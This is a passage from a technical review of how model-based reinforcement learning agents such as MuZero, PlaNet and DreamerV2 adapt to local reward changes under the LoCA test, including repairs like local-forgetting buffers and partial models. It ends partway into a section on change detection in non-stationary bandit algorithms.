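The table gives regrets in thousands of steps. The middle column measures ordinary learning speed, because the learners started task B from scratch. The last column gives the LoCA regret, measured after phases 1 and 2.

| Learner | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model, full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Same, step size cut to a tenth | 78.79 | 0 |
| Same, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
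| Model, updates current state only | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Same, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

Van Seijen and colleagues slowed the full planner's learning in two ways, by cutting its step size and by adding an irrelevant random variable that multiplied the number of states. With five times as many states, the planner learned task B from scratch about as fast as Sarsa(λ), so comparing sample efficiency would not have distinguished the two methods. The planner's LoCA regret was 0, while Sarsa(λ)'s was 14.92. With the smaller step size, the planner learned more slowly than Q-learning but still had a regret of 0.

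One reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues correctly pointed out that a slow learner can score 0 only if phase 2 is long enough for it to correct its model. A regret of 0 therefore shows only that the agent could use the new reward everywhere once it knew about it, not how quickly it noticed the change.

Regrets above 0 are harder to interpret. The model-based learner that updated only its current state had a regret of 1.72. With ten times as many states, its regret rose to 15.67, slightly worse than that of Sarsa(λ), which has no model. If an agent plans poorly, its score also depends on how fast it relearns in phase 3.

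Some models can make adaptation worse. When a model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, the prediction depends on what the agent does in between, which the model learns from the agent's old behaviour. A learner with such a model had a LoCA regret of 24.87. Van Seijen and colleagues included it because MuZero, the agent they tested next, also depends partly on its past behaviour.

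### How MuZero plans

MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plans without being given the rules of its environment. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

MuZero's first network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third network takes a hidden state and estimates which actions look promising (the policy) and how much reward will follow (the value). MuZero only has to predict the rewards, policies and values it needs for planning, not what the next screen will look like.

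Before each move, MuZero runs a search that simulates 800 possible futures in board games and 50 in Atari. The search favours actions that the policy network recommends or that have led to good results in earlier simulations. Each simulation ends after some number of steps, and the value network estimates the reward that would have followed.

That last estimate is a cached value, so an agent that plans can still act on a stale one. Suppose the reward at the left exit of the two-corridor maze has dropped from 4 to 1, and the agent's model already includes the change. A search from S that looks four moves ahead reaches the exit and correctly values going left at 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. A search that looks two moves ahead stops in L2, where the stored value is still 3.6. It values going left at 0.9² × 3.6 = 2.916, so the agent goes left.

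MuZero also trains its value network partly on old estimates. In Atari, the target for each state is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the next n rewards the agent actually received, and ν is the value its search calculated when it reached the nth step. Wan and colleagues note that MuZero keeps ν in its replay buffer. During phase 2 it adds new records only from the area around T1. Its records from everywhere else still contain values calculated when T1 paid 4, so training on them maintains the stale values. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze repeats the search on old records with the latest network. In principle, this could spread a correction outwards from T1.

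### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at almost zero speed. Near the top, every action pushed the car to the right, so it couldn't avoid T1. Phase 1 lasted 200,000 steps, phase 2 lasted 5,000 and phase 3 lasted 40,000.

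The researchers varied two of MuZero's settings. One is search exploration, which controls how far the simulated futures may depart from what the agent would normally do. The other is what the paper calls search depth. The regrets are again in thousands of steps.

| Learner | "Depth" | Search exploration | Without phases 1 and 2 | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | – | – | 12.55 | 7.30 |
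| MuZero | 3 | 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero | 3 | 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.1 | 14.45 | 6.12 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.2 | 12.16 | 2.46 |
| MuZero | 5 | 0.4 | 13.57 | 4.66 |

The best version of MuZero had less than a third of Sarsa's LoCA regret, although it learned more slowly than Sarsa when trained without the first two phases. The comparison somewhat favours MuZero, because its regret of 2.24 is the best result from several settings, while the table includes only one version of Sarsa. With search exploration at 0.1, MuZero's lead over Sarsa is about the size of the statistical error.

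Raising the "depth" from 3 to 5 improved ordinary learning but not the LoCA regret. The meta-review of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues reports that in their code this setting controls how many steps ahead MuZero is trained to predict, not how deep it searches, so the result doesn't show whether deeper search helps. Search depth could well matter here, since the car needs about 80 to 120 steps to reach a terminal from the test area. Each of MuZero's 50 simulations adds one step to the search, so it couldn't look that far ahead.

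MuZero performed best with a search exploration setting of 0.2, and at 0.6 or above it no longer learned the right behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that the model is accurate only for futures close to the agent's usual behaviour, so errors accumulate when the search moves further from it. Later evidence from He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) supports this. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, they trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the true rewards. The predictions got worse as the evaluated behaviour differed more from the behaviour that produced the training data. An agent that has spent the end of phase 1 driving to T1 has to evaluate such unfamiliar behaviour when T2 becomes the better choice.

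The team also tried PlaNet, which plans with a learned model but has no value network. PlaNet never learned to solve Mountain Car, so it had no learned behaviour to adapt and the team couldn't calculate its regret. It probably failed because the task takes too many steps. PlaNet had succeeded on problems such as Reacher, where a simulated arm needs only 10 to 15 steps to reach its target.

### Why later papers describe the result as a failure

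Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that MuZero did substantially better than Sarsa but was still fairly far from ideal model-based behaviour. Later descriptions were harsher, with Wan and colleagues writing in 2022 that MuZero could not adapt effectively even on simple tasks. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, wrote that it "lacks this core capability".

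These papers applied a stricter standard to the 2020 result and did not report new tests of MuZero. Under this standard, adaptation during phase 2 is pass or fail, and any regret above 0 counts as a failure.

The stricter standard is justified because different agents can have the same regret. A regret of 2,240 steps could come from an agent that reached T2 in about 94 per cent of its tests throughout phase 3, or from one that learned nothing useful in phase 2, failed every test for 2,240 steps and then succeeded every time. The second agent only relearned quickly once it could visit T2 again, which a model-free agent can also do.

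Still, "lacks" claims slightly more than the 2020 data support. MuZero had only 5,000 steps in phase 2, while Wan and colleagues allowed simpler learners two million in their own Mountain Car tests. Their argument about stored values suggests that more steps wouldn't have helped MuZero much, but only a new run could confirm this.

### Criticisms and the revised test

Reviewers of van Seijen and colleagues' paper generally liked the idea but found problems with the score. An agent that adapts immediately but reaches T2 in only 90 per cent of tests adds 100 steps of regret for every 1,000 steps of training, for as long as the experiment runs. It can therefore score worse than an agent that fails completely at first and later becomes perfect. The score also ignores how direct the agent's route is, as long as it arrives within the time limit.

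Another reviewer pointed out that a model-free program might adapt very quickly, such as the Brute, which memorises sequences of actions and the reward each one produced. Training near T1 would not change such a program's records of longer routes, but it might replace them quickly in phase 3 and get a low regret without planning.

The reviewers also doubted that results from a small grid and Mountain Car would carry over to harder problems. Many environments don't let an experimenter confine the agent to one area, and Atari games have to restart from the beginning. One reviewer thought task B was too easy because a car tends to roll to the bottom of a valley anyway. But MuZero had trouble reaching T2, which required the car to be almost stationary, and the team had to start half of its training episodes near the bottom.

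Another objection was that a regret of 0 may not be worth the computation it takes. The full planner in the grid recalculated everything after each observation, and an agent that does this could be too slow to use.

Wan and colleagues, including van Seijen, added that the regret depends on where the test episodes start and how long they last. If moves are partly random, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong terminal, so its regret isn't 0. They also objected to measuring adaptation in phase 3, because by then the agent can visit the whole environment and correct its stale values through ordinary experience.

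The revised test starts episodes throughout the environment and compares the agent's average return with that of the best policy. It no longer uses a time limit or regret. An agent counts as adaptive if its return gets close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2, and as non-adaptive if this happens only in phase 1.

Phase 3 is now optional, but it helps explain failures. An agent that still does badly after long training in phase 3 may be unable to learn task B under any conditions. Or it may have stopped learning because its designers made its step size or exploration shrink over time, which is easy to fix.

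The revised test no longer measures partial success, so an agent that corrects half of its choices gets the same label as one that corrects none. It also has no fixed threshold for "close to the best possible". But it is the better test for yes-or-no questions about planning, because an agent can't pass by relearning in phase 3.

### What the test leaves out

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe LoCA as an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It tests only whether an agent can use new information to change its behaviour in places it hasn't visited recently. The experimenters put the agent right next to the change, so the test doesn't measure exploration.

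LoCA also tests only changes that make the agent's preferred option worse. An agent with a perfect planner and no exploration would pass, but it would miss an improvement at T2, just as the greedy agent in the maze missed the improvement at the right exit.

In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) point out that the test measures only performance on the current task, whereas an agent that learns continually also has to keep its earlier skills. They made two harder versions of LoCA. One adds random variation to the rewards, and the other also makes the ground around T1 slippery in phase 2, so that the agent's moves sometimes fail.

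As with the revaluation tests on people, passing this test doesn't show whether the agent planned during it or corrected its stored values by replay beforehand.

The MuZero result is six years old. Alver and colleagues appear to have published the most recent LoCA tests, which covered PlaNet and Dreamer, another agent that plans with a learned model. The standard versions of both agents failed, and modified versions passed. Later work on Dreamer agents has used other tests. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) found that a standard Dreamer agent struggled when its objective changed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) extends the newer DreamerV3 with a system that detects unfamiliar conditions and automatically retrains the agent.

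*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a failure that LoCA would not detect. Its DreamerV2 agent had learned to reach a goal by a long route that avoided lava. After the environment changed, the agent's model continued to predict harm from the lava. The long route still worked, so the agent kept using it and never collected the experience that would have corrected the model.

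## Why PlaNet and Dreamer failed to adapt, and two repairs

PlaNet and DreamerV2, like MuZero, have trouble adapting to a local change. Both failed the revised LoCA test when Wan and colleagues ran it on them in 2022. By studying simpler learners, Wan and colleagues also found four faults that can make a model-based agent behave as if nothing had changed. The agent may update stored values only for the state it is in, its model may depend on its old policy, its replay buffer may mix outdated samples with new ones, or its model may lose what it learned about places the agent has stopped visiting.

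### Updating values only where the agent is

Wan and colleagues compared three learners in their grid, two of which differed only in which square they updated. After the change, each spent 50,000 steps in the zone around T1. The one that adapted updated a randomly chosen square at every step, so each of the grid's 100 squares got about 500 updates, enough to spread what it had learned about T1 across the grid. The other updated only the square it was in, so all 50,000 of its updates went to squares inside the zone.

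The learner that failed had a model with the correct map of the grid and the new reward at T1. But it chose each move by using the model to look only one step ahead, then relying on the stored value of the next square. Outside the zone, those values still reflected a reward of 4.

Wan and colleagues think this fault partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero's replay buffer keeps the old values of states it has stopped visiting.

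### Predictions that depend on the old policy

The third learner updated random squares, like the one that adapted, but its model predicted two steps at a time, so its predictions depended on its old policy.

For example, in a row of squares with T1 at the left end and T2 at the right, the agent walks left from almost everywhere by the end of phase 1. If it steps left from square 10, it is in square 8 two steps later. If it steps right, it reaches square 11 and then steps left as usual, so the model predicts that it will be back in square 10. Apart from rare random moves, no plan built from these predictions leads from square 10 to T2.

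The predictions were accurate for the policy that produced them. They become misleading when the agent needs a different policy, and in phase 2 the agent can't correct them because it never leaves the zone around T1. A one-step model avoids this problem because it records that stepping right from square 10 leads to square 11, which is true whatever the agent does next.

Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured the effect in 2020 in a version of the grid without random moves. The table gives regrets in thousands of training steps.

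| Model predicts | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Predicting further ahead made ordinary learning faster but adaptation much slower. After the first two phases, the five-step learner did no better than when it started from scratch.

Both learners that failed in Wan and colleagues' comparison scored below Sarsa(λ) because they mostly paced back and forth, while Sarsa(λ) still collected the reduced reward at T1. Sarsa(λ)'s higher score therefore doesn't mean that it adapted.

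### How PlaNet and DreamerV2 use their models

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn a world model, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers and the reward will change after each action. They train it on sequences from a replay buffer.

At every step, PlaNet searches for a plan by trying random action sequences in the model, keeping the best ones, generating new sequences similar to those, and repeating. It then carries out the first action of the final plan and searches again. Wan and colleagues had it consider 4,000 sequences of 50 actions and refine them 25 times, because with a smaller search some runs got stuck on the worse target even before the change.

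DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience, which it uses to train a policy network and a value network. When it acts, it just follows the policy. Murphy calls this background planning.

DreamerV2 can therefore have stale values as well as a stale model. PlaNet stores no values, so if it keeps heading for the wrong target, the cause is probably its model.

### The Reacher experiment

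In Reacher, a simulated arm made of two connected bars has to move its tip to a target. The agent sees only a 64-by-64-pixel image. Wan and colleagues put two targets, T1 and T2, in opposite corners, with LoCA's one-way boundary around T1. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent collects a target's reward on each step that the tip stays there. After the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, an agent that still goes there earns about half what it could earn at T2.

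DreamerV2 trained for a million steps before the change and then for 500,000 steps inside the boundary. PlaNet trained for 300,000 steps before the change and 250,000 after it. Wan and colleagues ran two versions of each agent. One kept every sample in its replay buffer. For the other, they emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. This gave the second version an advantage, because LoCA agents normally get no signal that anything has changed.

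Neither agent adapted in either version. To see why, Wan and colleagues mapped the reward each agent's model predicted for every position of the tip.

When Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues repeated the DreamerV2 test with the full buffer in 2023, they reported a predicted reward of about 2.5 at T1. The true reward was 1, and any prediction above 2 makes T1 look better than T2. This error is due to interference, in which outdated samples in the buffer distort what the agent learns from new ones. If the model predicts the average of its samples, a prediction of 2.5 means that half of the T1 samples it trains on still show a reward of 4. New samples would have to make up more than two-thirds of the total for the prediction to fall below 2.

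With the emptied buffer, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly, but its predictions everywhere else, including at T2, were completely wrong. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many states. Training it only on images from around T1 therefore also changes its predictions for the rest of the environment. A table doesn't have this problem because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

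The agents with full buffers also did badly in phase 3, when they could go anywhere again. DreamerV2 kept choosing T1 even when Wan and colleagues made this phase much longer. In the two-corridor maze, the agent took four runs to correct its value for an option that had become worse, because it was still using that option. Here the agent kept collecting samples showing that T1 had become worse, but it also kept training on samples from before the change. Interference from these old samples may not be the whole explanation, since new samples should eventually outnumber them. The agent may also have stopped exploring enough to find T2.

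### Why changing the buffer's size doesn't help

An ordinary replay buffer drops its oldest samples once it is full, so changing its size reduces one fault but worsens the other. A large buffer keeps outdated samples from T1 for a long time, while a small one soon loses the samples from everywhere else, which are old but still correct.

Wan and colleagues looked for a medium-sized buffer that would let a neural-network version of Dyna adapt on the Mountain Car task, but didn't find one. They tried buffers of 300,000 and 3 million samples, and a sampling rule that drew half of each batch from samples with a reward. The larger buffer with this rule worked best, but the agent still didn't reach a good policy after the change. When they trained it for longer, its model lost the reward at T2 completely.

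Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested more buffer sizes in a small grid world that the agent saw as an image. With the two largest buffers, of 900,000 and 1.8 million samples, the agent came close to the best return for a while after the change and then got worse. For a time, the buffers held enough new samples from T1 to outweigh the old ones there, and enough old samples from elsewhere to prevent forgetting.

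The loss of old samples, which they blame for the later decline, can't explain it for the largest buffer. The experiment lasted 1.8 million steps, so that buffer never had to drop anything. Its old samples just became rare. By the end, at least five in six samples came from the four squares around T1, and the agent trained on random draws from this mixture. Alver and colleagues describe this as a separate problem, in which the model becomes skewed towards whatever fills the buffer. Unlimited storage therefore wouldn't prevent forgetting unless the agent also changed how it sampled.

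Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also tried reservoir sampling, a standard method that keeps a random selection of everything the agent has seen. It failed on Mountain Car because it neither removes outdated samples nor prevents samples collected near T1 from dominating the replay buffer.

### A learner without a neural network

Wan and colleagues did get one learner to adapt on Mountain Car, by replacing the neural networks with tile coding. Tile coding lays several overlapping grids over the car's possible positions and speeds. The best version without random moves used five grids of 14 by 14 tiles. Each state falls into one tile of each grid, and the learner adds the weights of those five tiles to get the state's value. Training on one state changes only five of the 980 weights, so it affects only states that share a tile with it.

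They called the learner adaptive linear Dyna. It avoids each of the four faults:

- It makes planning updates for states all over the environment.
- Its model predicts one step at a time.
- It trains the model on each new sample as it arrives, without replaying old rewards.
- Its tiles keep training near T1 from changing predictions elsewhere.

The learner keeps a buffer of visited states to plan from. The buffer stores only the states, so an old entry can't contain an outdated reward. The model supplies the rewards and next states.

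An earlier version of linear Dyna, from 2012, failed the same test. Each of its planning updates used a single tile, which doesn't correspond to any real state of the car. The main change was to plan from states the car had visited, and this brought the learner close to the best return after the reward fell. The changed learner adapted even when half of the car's moves were random. Sarsa(λ) failed to adapt.

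Success depended on the settings. If the buffer of visited states was too small, states near T1 soon filled it and planning no longer reached the rest of the environment. With too little exploration, the learner usually went to T2 in phase 1, even though T1 was better then. It kept going to T2 after the change made T2 the right choice, so it appeared to adapt without changing its behaviour. The revised test detects such cases by also requiring a good return in phase 1.

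Tile coding suits Mountain Car because two numbers describe the car's state. With ten numbers, a single grid of the same fineness would need about 290 billion tiles, and an image contains thousands of numbers. The result shows that the four faults are avoidable, but agents that take images as input still need neural networks.

### Forgetting only nearby samples

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the rule for dropping samples. When a new sample arrives, their local forgetting buffer removes the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood instead of the oldest one overall. New samples from T1 therefore replace old samples from T1 and leave those from T2 in the buffer.

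The buffer needs a way to tell which states are near each other. Two images can look almost identical although the agent would need many steps to get from one to the other. So the agent first moves at random, for 100,000 steps in Mountain Car, and trains a separate network f that turns each state into a short list of numbers. Training minimises

L = Σ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

Here s′ is a state one action away from s, each s̄ is a state drawn at random, and β is a positive constant. The first part pulls neighbouring states together, and the second pushes random states away from s until their squared distances from it add up to β. In Mountain Car, β was 10 and each comparison used 128 random states, so random pairs should end up about 0.28 apart.

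After this stage the network stays fixed. For each new sample, the buffer then does the following:

1. It measures the distance from the new sample's starting state to that of every stored sample.
2. It picks out the stored samples within a set distance, which was 0.005 in Mountain Car.
3. If their number has reached a set limit, it removes the oldest of them.
4. It adds the new sample.

The limit in Mountain Car was one sample per neighbourhood, so a single return visit was enough to replace an outdated record. In the grid world the buffer kept 100 samples for each of the 256 possible states, and higher limits worked better. One reason may be that the buffer compares only states, not actions, so a state where the agent can make three different moves needs several samples to cover them all.

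With this buffer, the version of Dyna that had failed came close to the best return in both environments after the change. The buffer stored about 30,000 samples in Mountain Car, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, and about 26,000 in the grid world, compared with 1.8 million. A hand-written distance formula for Mountain Car worked no better than the learned one.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 needed a more complicated version of local forgetting because they train on sequences of steps, and removing single steps would leave gaps in them. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore kept the sequences in one buffer and a list of starting states in another, and applied local forgetting to the list. When a state drops off the list, the agent stops training on its reward but can still use the step to learn how the arm moves.

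Both agents then adapted in Reacher. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets moved every episode. Its model predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and still predicted the correct reward at T2.

The method has several limits. The buffer compares each new sample with every stored one, so each step takes more computation as the buffer grows. The network that measures distance learns from random movement, which may never reach large parts of a harder environment. That network also stays fixed, so its distances can become outdated too. If a door closes, two rooms that were one step apart may now be fifty steps apart, but the buffer will still treat them as neighbours.

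Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only reward changes, and only in tasks that were easy to explore. In Reacher, the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. They warn that longer tasks may require better planning as well as a better buffer.

### Separate models for separate places

Alver and colleagues split the model into partial models, each covering one part of the environment. In the simplest version, each partial model has its own neural network and replay buffer, so training on new samples from T1 can't alter what the agent has learned about T2.

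The agent identifies the parts from an initial period of random movement. It trains a network that places states with similar rewards close together, then groups the states with a standard clustering method. Every run produced three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else.

The agent also has to detect the change. It trains a classifier on the rewards it has seen and on invented rewards it has never seen, which it labels as anomalous. When the classifier gives a real reward this label, the agent identifies the state's group and empties that group's buffer. From then on it retrains only that group's model, but it keeps using all three models to update its values.

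Three separate networks took three times as much memory and time as one. Another version used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It keeps a single buffer, with three lists that record which samples belong to which group, and a single network with three output layers for predicting rewards. After a change, the agent freezes all of the network except the reward layer that needs correcting.

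Both versions of Dyna with partial models adapted in Mountain Car and the grid world. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted in Reacher, using the version of partial models that needs less compute. All of these agents adapted much faster than agents with the local forgetting buffer. This makes sense because the agents with partial models discard all the outdated samples from T1 at once and then retrain only a small part of the model.

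Results followed the same pattern in Alver and colleagues' two harder versions of LoCA. In the version with random rewards, the average reward at T1 fell from 4 to 1 while the noise was roughly half a point, so the change was easier to detect than a smaller drop would have been.

In the task with slippery ground around T1, one move in five slipped. Success on this task is weaker evidence than it may seem that partial models can handle changed dynamics (the way states follow from actions). The model that freezes the part of its network that predicts movement can't learn that the ground has become slippery. It could still do well, because going to T2 is the best choice elsewhere whether or not the ground near T1 is slippery. A test in which the route to T2 became slippery or blocked would be more informative.

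Partial models also fit the LoCA test unusually well, because grouping states by reward recovers exactly the test's layout of two places with rewards and one large area without. In an environment where many places had the same reward, the agent might put them all in one group, and a change at one of them would then make it discard good samples from the others. The classifier might also miss a change that involved only familiar rewards, such as T1 and T2 swapping their rewards of 4 and 2.

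The local forgetting buffer replaces old samples all the time, so it doesn't need to detect a change. It is slower but requires fewer assumptions about what a change will look like. Neither repair helps an agent that never visits the place that changed.

### Newer agents

Nobody appears to have published a LoCA test of DreamerV3 or of TD-MPC2, a newer agent that combines short plans with a value network. The failures described here were found in agents from 2019 and 2020, and it is unknown whether their successors share them. DreamerV3 still trains its model from a replay buffer, so the same interference could occur.

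Recent work on adaptation mostly doesn't address changes in reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* studies changes in a robot's dynamics and leaves changes in reward to future research. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) and *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) study when an agent should discard old data after the dynamics change. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), the agent is given each new reward function and can plan with it immediately. A LoCA agent has to discover the new reward itself, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed at this step.

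The closest evidence on DreamerV3 comes from *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), which trained agents of this family on several tasks in turn without ever clearing their replay buffers. The world model still distinguished the rewards of earlier tasks, and its value estimates for those tasks had not degraded, but the policy network no longer performed them. More reinforcement learning on imagined experience didn't restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training the policy to copy the best of the model's imagined attempts restored it in all three, without any new experience.

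Nijjer's agents had to keep old skills, while a LoCA agent has to replace an outdated one, so the experiment doesn't show how DreamerV3 would do on LoCA. It does suggest that fixing the model may not be enough for a Dreamer agent, because the agent acts through its policy network, which can be wrong even when the model is right.

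## Forgetting and change detection in bandit problems

In a bandit problem, we can calculate exactly how long an outdated estimate will last, which nobody can do for PlaNet or DreamerV2 because they have too many parts. The learner chooses repeatedly among a few options with unknown average payoffs. Its choices never change its situation, so it needs only one estimate per option. Sutton and Barto's test with ten noisy actions and the choice between a safe and a risky button were both bandit problems.

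Researchers score a bandit learner by its regret, the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. (The LoCA regret is different, since it counts training steps.) When payoffs can change, they usually compare the learner's choice with whichever option is best at that moment:

R = Σ (best average payoff in round t − average payoff of the chosen option in round t)

### How fast an average forgets

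Suppose an option has paid 0.8 on average over 1,000 tries. Its average payoff then falls to 0.2, while its rival pays 0.5. If the learner keeps a plain average of all payoffs, the estimate reaches 0.5 after n more tries, where

(1,000 × 0.8 + n × 0.2) / (1,000 + n) = 0.5

This gives n = 1,000. Each of those tries earns 0.3 less than the rival would, so the learner loses 300 in total.

After an option's average payoff drops from 0.8 to 0.2, a learner that averages only the last 100 payoffs needs about 50 tries of that option to lower its estimate to 0.5, because by then half of its window holds new payoffs. With a constant step size of 0.05, the estimate falls to just below 0.5 in 14 tries, because the gap between the estimate and 0.2 halves in that time.

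Forgetting makes the estimate noisier when nothing changes. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of each estimate before the fall, if the option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

| Estimate | Tries needed to reach 0.5 | Noise before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| Last 100 payoffs | 50 | 0.040 |
| Step size 0.05 | 14 | 0.064 |

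This noise matters when the alternative is nearly as good. If the option's true average is 0.8 and the alternative yields 0.7, the estimate with the constant step size is below 0.7 about 7 per cent of the time. The windowed estimate is below 0.7 about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the plain average almost never is. A greedy learner may switch to the alternative when its estimate is that low, so forgetting makes the hot stove effect more likely.

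### Sliding-window and discounted UCB

A standard way to explore in bandit problems is to add a bonus to each option's estimate and choose the highest total. The total is called an upper confidence bound, or UCB. In the basic version, UCB-1, it is

average payoff + B × √(ξ ln t / N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the learner has tried the option, B is the largest possible payoff and ξ (xi) is a constant. An option that has been tried only a few times gets a large bonus, so the learner goes back to it even if its average payoff is low.

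But these return visits soon become rare. Suppose two options have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, B is 1 and ξ is ½. Ignoring noise, UCB-1 has tried the worse option about 45 times after 10,000 rounds and about 61 times after 100,000. With only about 16 tries in the last 90,000 rounds, it could take a very long time to discover that the worse option has improved.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions that forget. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last τ (tau) rounds:

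average payoff in the window + B × √(ξ ln(min(t, τ)) / N)

N is now the number of times the learner tried the option within the window. The window covers a fixed number of rounds, so an option's records drop out of it when the learner stops trying that option. N then shrinks and the bonus grows until the learner tries the option again. With a window of 1,000 rounds, the learner in the example tries the worse option about 27 times in every 1,000 rounds, however long the run. Over 100,000 rounds it loses about 800 in reward, compared with 18 for UCB-1.

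Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, forgets gradually. It multiplies each payoff by γ once for every round that has passed since, so γ here shrinks old payoffs instead of future ones. The total is

weighted average payoff + 2B × √(ξ ln n / N)

where N is the sum of the weights on the option's own payoffs and n is the sum over all options.

Both versions have to balance two costs. For sliding-window UCB, the expected number of times the learner picks an option while another is better is at most roughly

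c × T ln τ / τ + τC

where T is the number of rounds, C is the number of changes and c depends mainly on how far apart the payoffs are. The left-hand term is the cost of relearning the same facts in every window. The right-hand term arises because outdated payoffs can mislead the learner for up to one full window after each change. Garivier and Moulines therefore recommend

τ = 2B√(T ln T / C) and γ = 1 − √(C/T) / (4B)

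For T = 10,000 rounds, C = 2 changes and payoffs between 0 and 1, this gives a window of 429 rounds or a discount factor of 0.9965. With settings chosen this way, regret grows in proportion to √(CT ln T) for the sliding window and √(CT) × ln T for discounting.

They tested the methods on three options that paid 1 with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third option's probability rose to 0.9 in round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 in round 5,000. UCB-1 found the improvement very quickly, because it had tried that option too rarely to be sure it was worse. After the fall, UCB-1 took a very long time to go back to the first option. By round 5,000 it had collected nearly 2,000 payoffs averaging 0.9 from the third option, and a plain average would have needed more than the remaining 5,000 rounds to drop below 0.5. The two forgetting versions adapted much faster after both changes.

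The Atari-playing agent in *Agent57* (2020) used a simplified sliding-window UCB with epsilon-greedy exploration. A designer has to choose the window length in advance, and the recommended formula for it requires knowing how many changes will occur. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Huang and Wang that adapts the window when an environment changes gradually, though it is for statistical learning in general.

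### The lower bound

Garivier and Moulines also proved that no learner can have very low regret both when nothing changes and when a poor option may improve. Take any learner and a problem with fixed payoffs. Under mild conditions, there is a second problem, in which the worst option becomes the best for a while, such that

regret with the change × regret without it ≥ c × T

A learner with low regret rarely tries bad options. Suppose it tries the worst option 45 times in 10,000 rounds. If we divide the run into 100 blocks of 100 rounds, the learner never tries that option in at least 55 of them. If the option becomes the best only during a block in which the learner doesn't try it, the learner gets the same payoffs as if nothing had changed, so it can't react.

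Regret of order √T is therefore the best a learner can guarantee for both problems. UCB-1's regret grows only with ln T when payoffs are fixed, but after a badly timed change it can be as large as T / ln T, which is almost a constant loss per round.

### Gradual drift

Counting changes makes little sense if payoffs drift a little in every round. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits the total movement instead. Its variation budget V caps the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any option's average payoff from one round to the next. A budget of 3 could cover slow drift throughout the run or larger movements early on.

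The best possible regret then grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). To see roughly where these powers come from, suppose the learner forgets everything every D rounds. Learning from scratch adds about √D regret each time, or T/√D over the whole run. Drift within a block can make the learner's estimates wrong for up to D rounds, which adds at most about VD regret in total. The two amounts are equal when D = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With T at 10,000 and V at 1, the learner should restart about every 464 rounds.

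Counting changes gives the better guarantee when changes are few and large, and the variation budget gives the better one when they are many and small. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a thousand changes of 0.001 each in 10,000 rounds give a bound of about 3,160 if we count changes and 464 if we use the variation budget. For a single jump of 0.6, the bounds are 100 if we count changes and about 390 if we use the variation budget. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that UCB methods with periodic restarts, sliding windows or discounting can all reach the best possible growth rate under a variation budget.

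### Restarting after an alarm

Windows and discounts discard good data even when nothing has changed. Active methods keep all their data until a statistical test detects a change, and then start again.

Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, combined UCB with CUSUM, a test that adds up deviations from an earlier average. Their method, CUSUM-UCB, first computes the average m of an option's first few payoffs. For each later payoff x, it updates two running totals:

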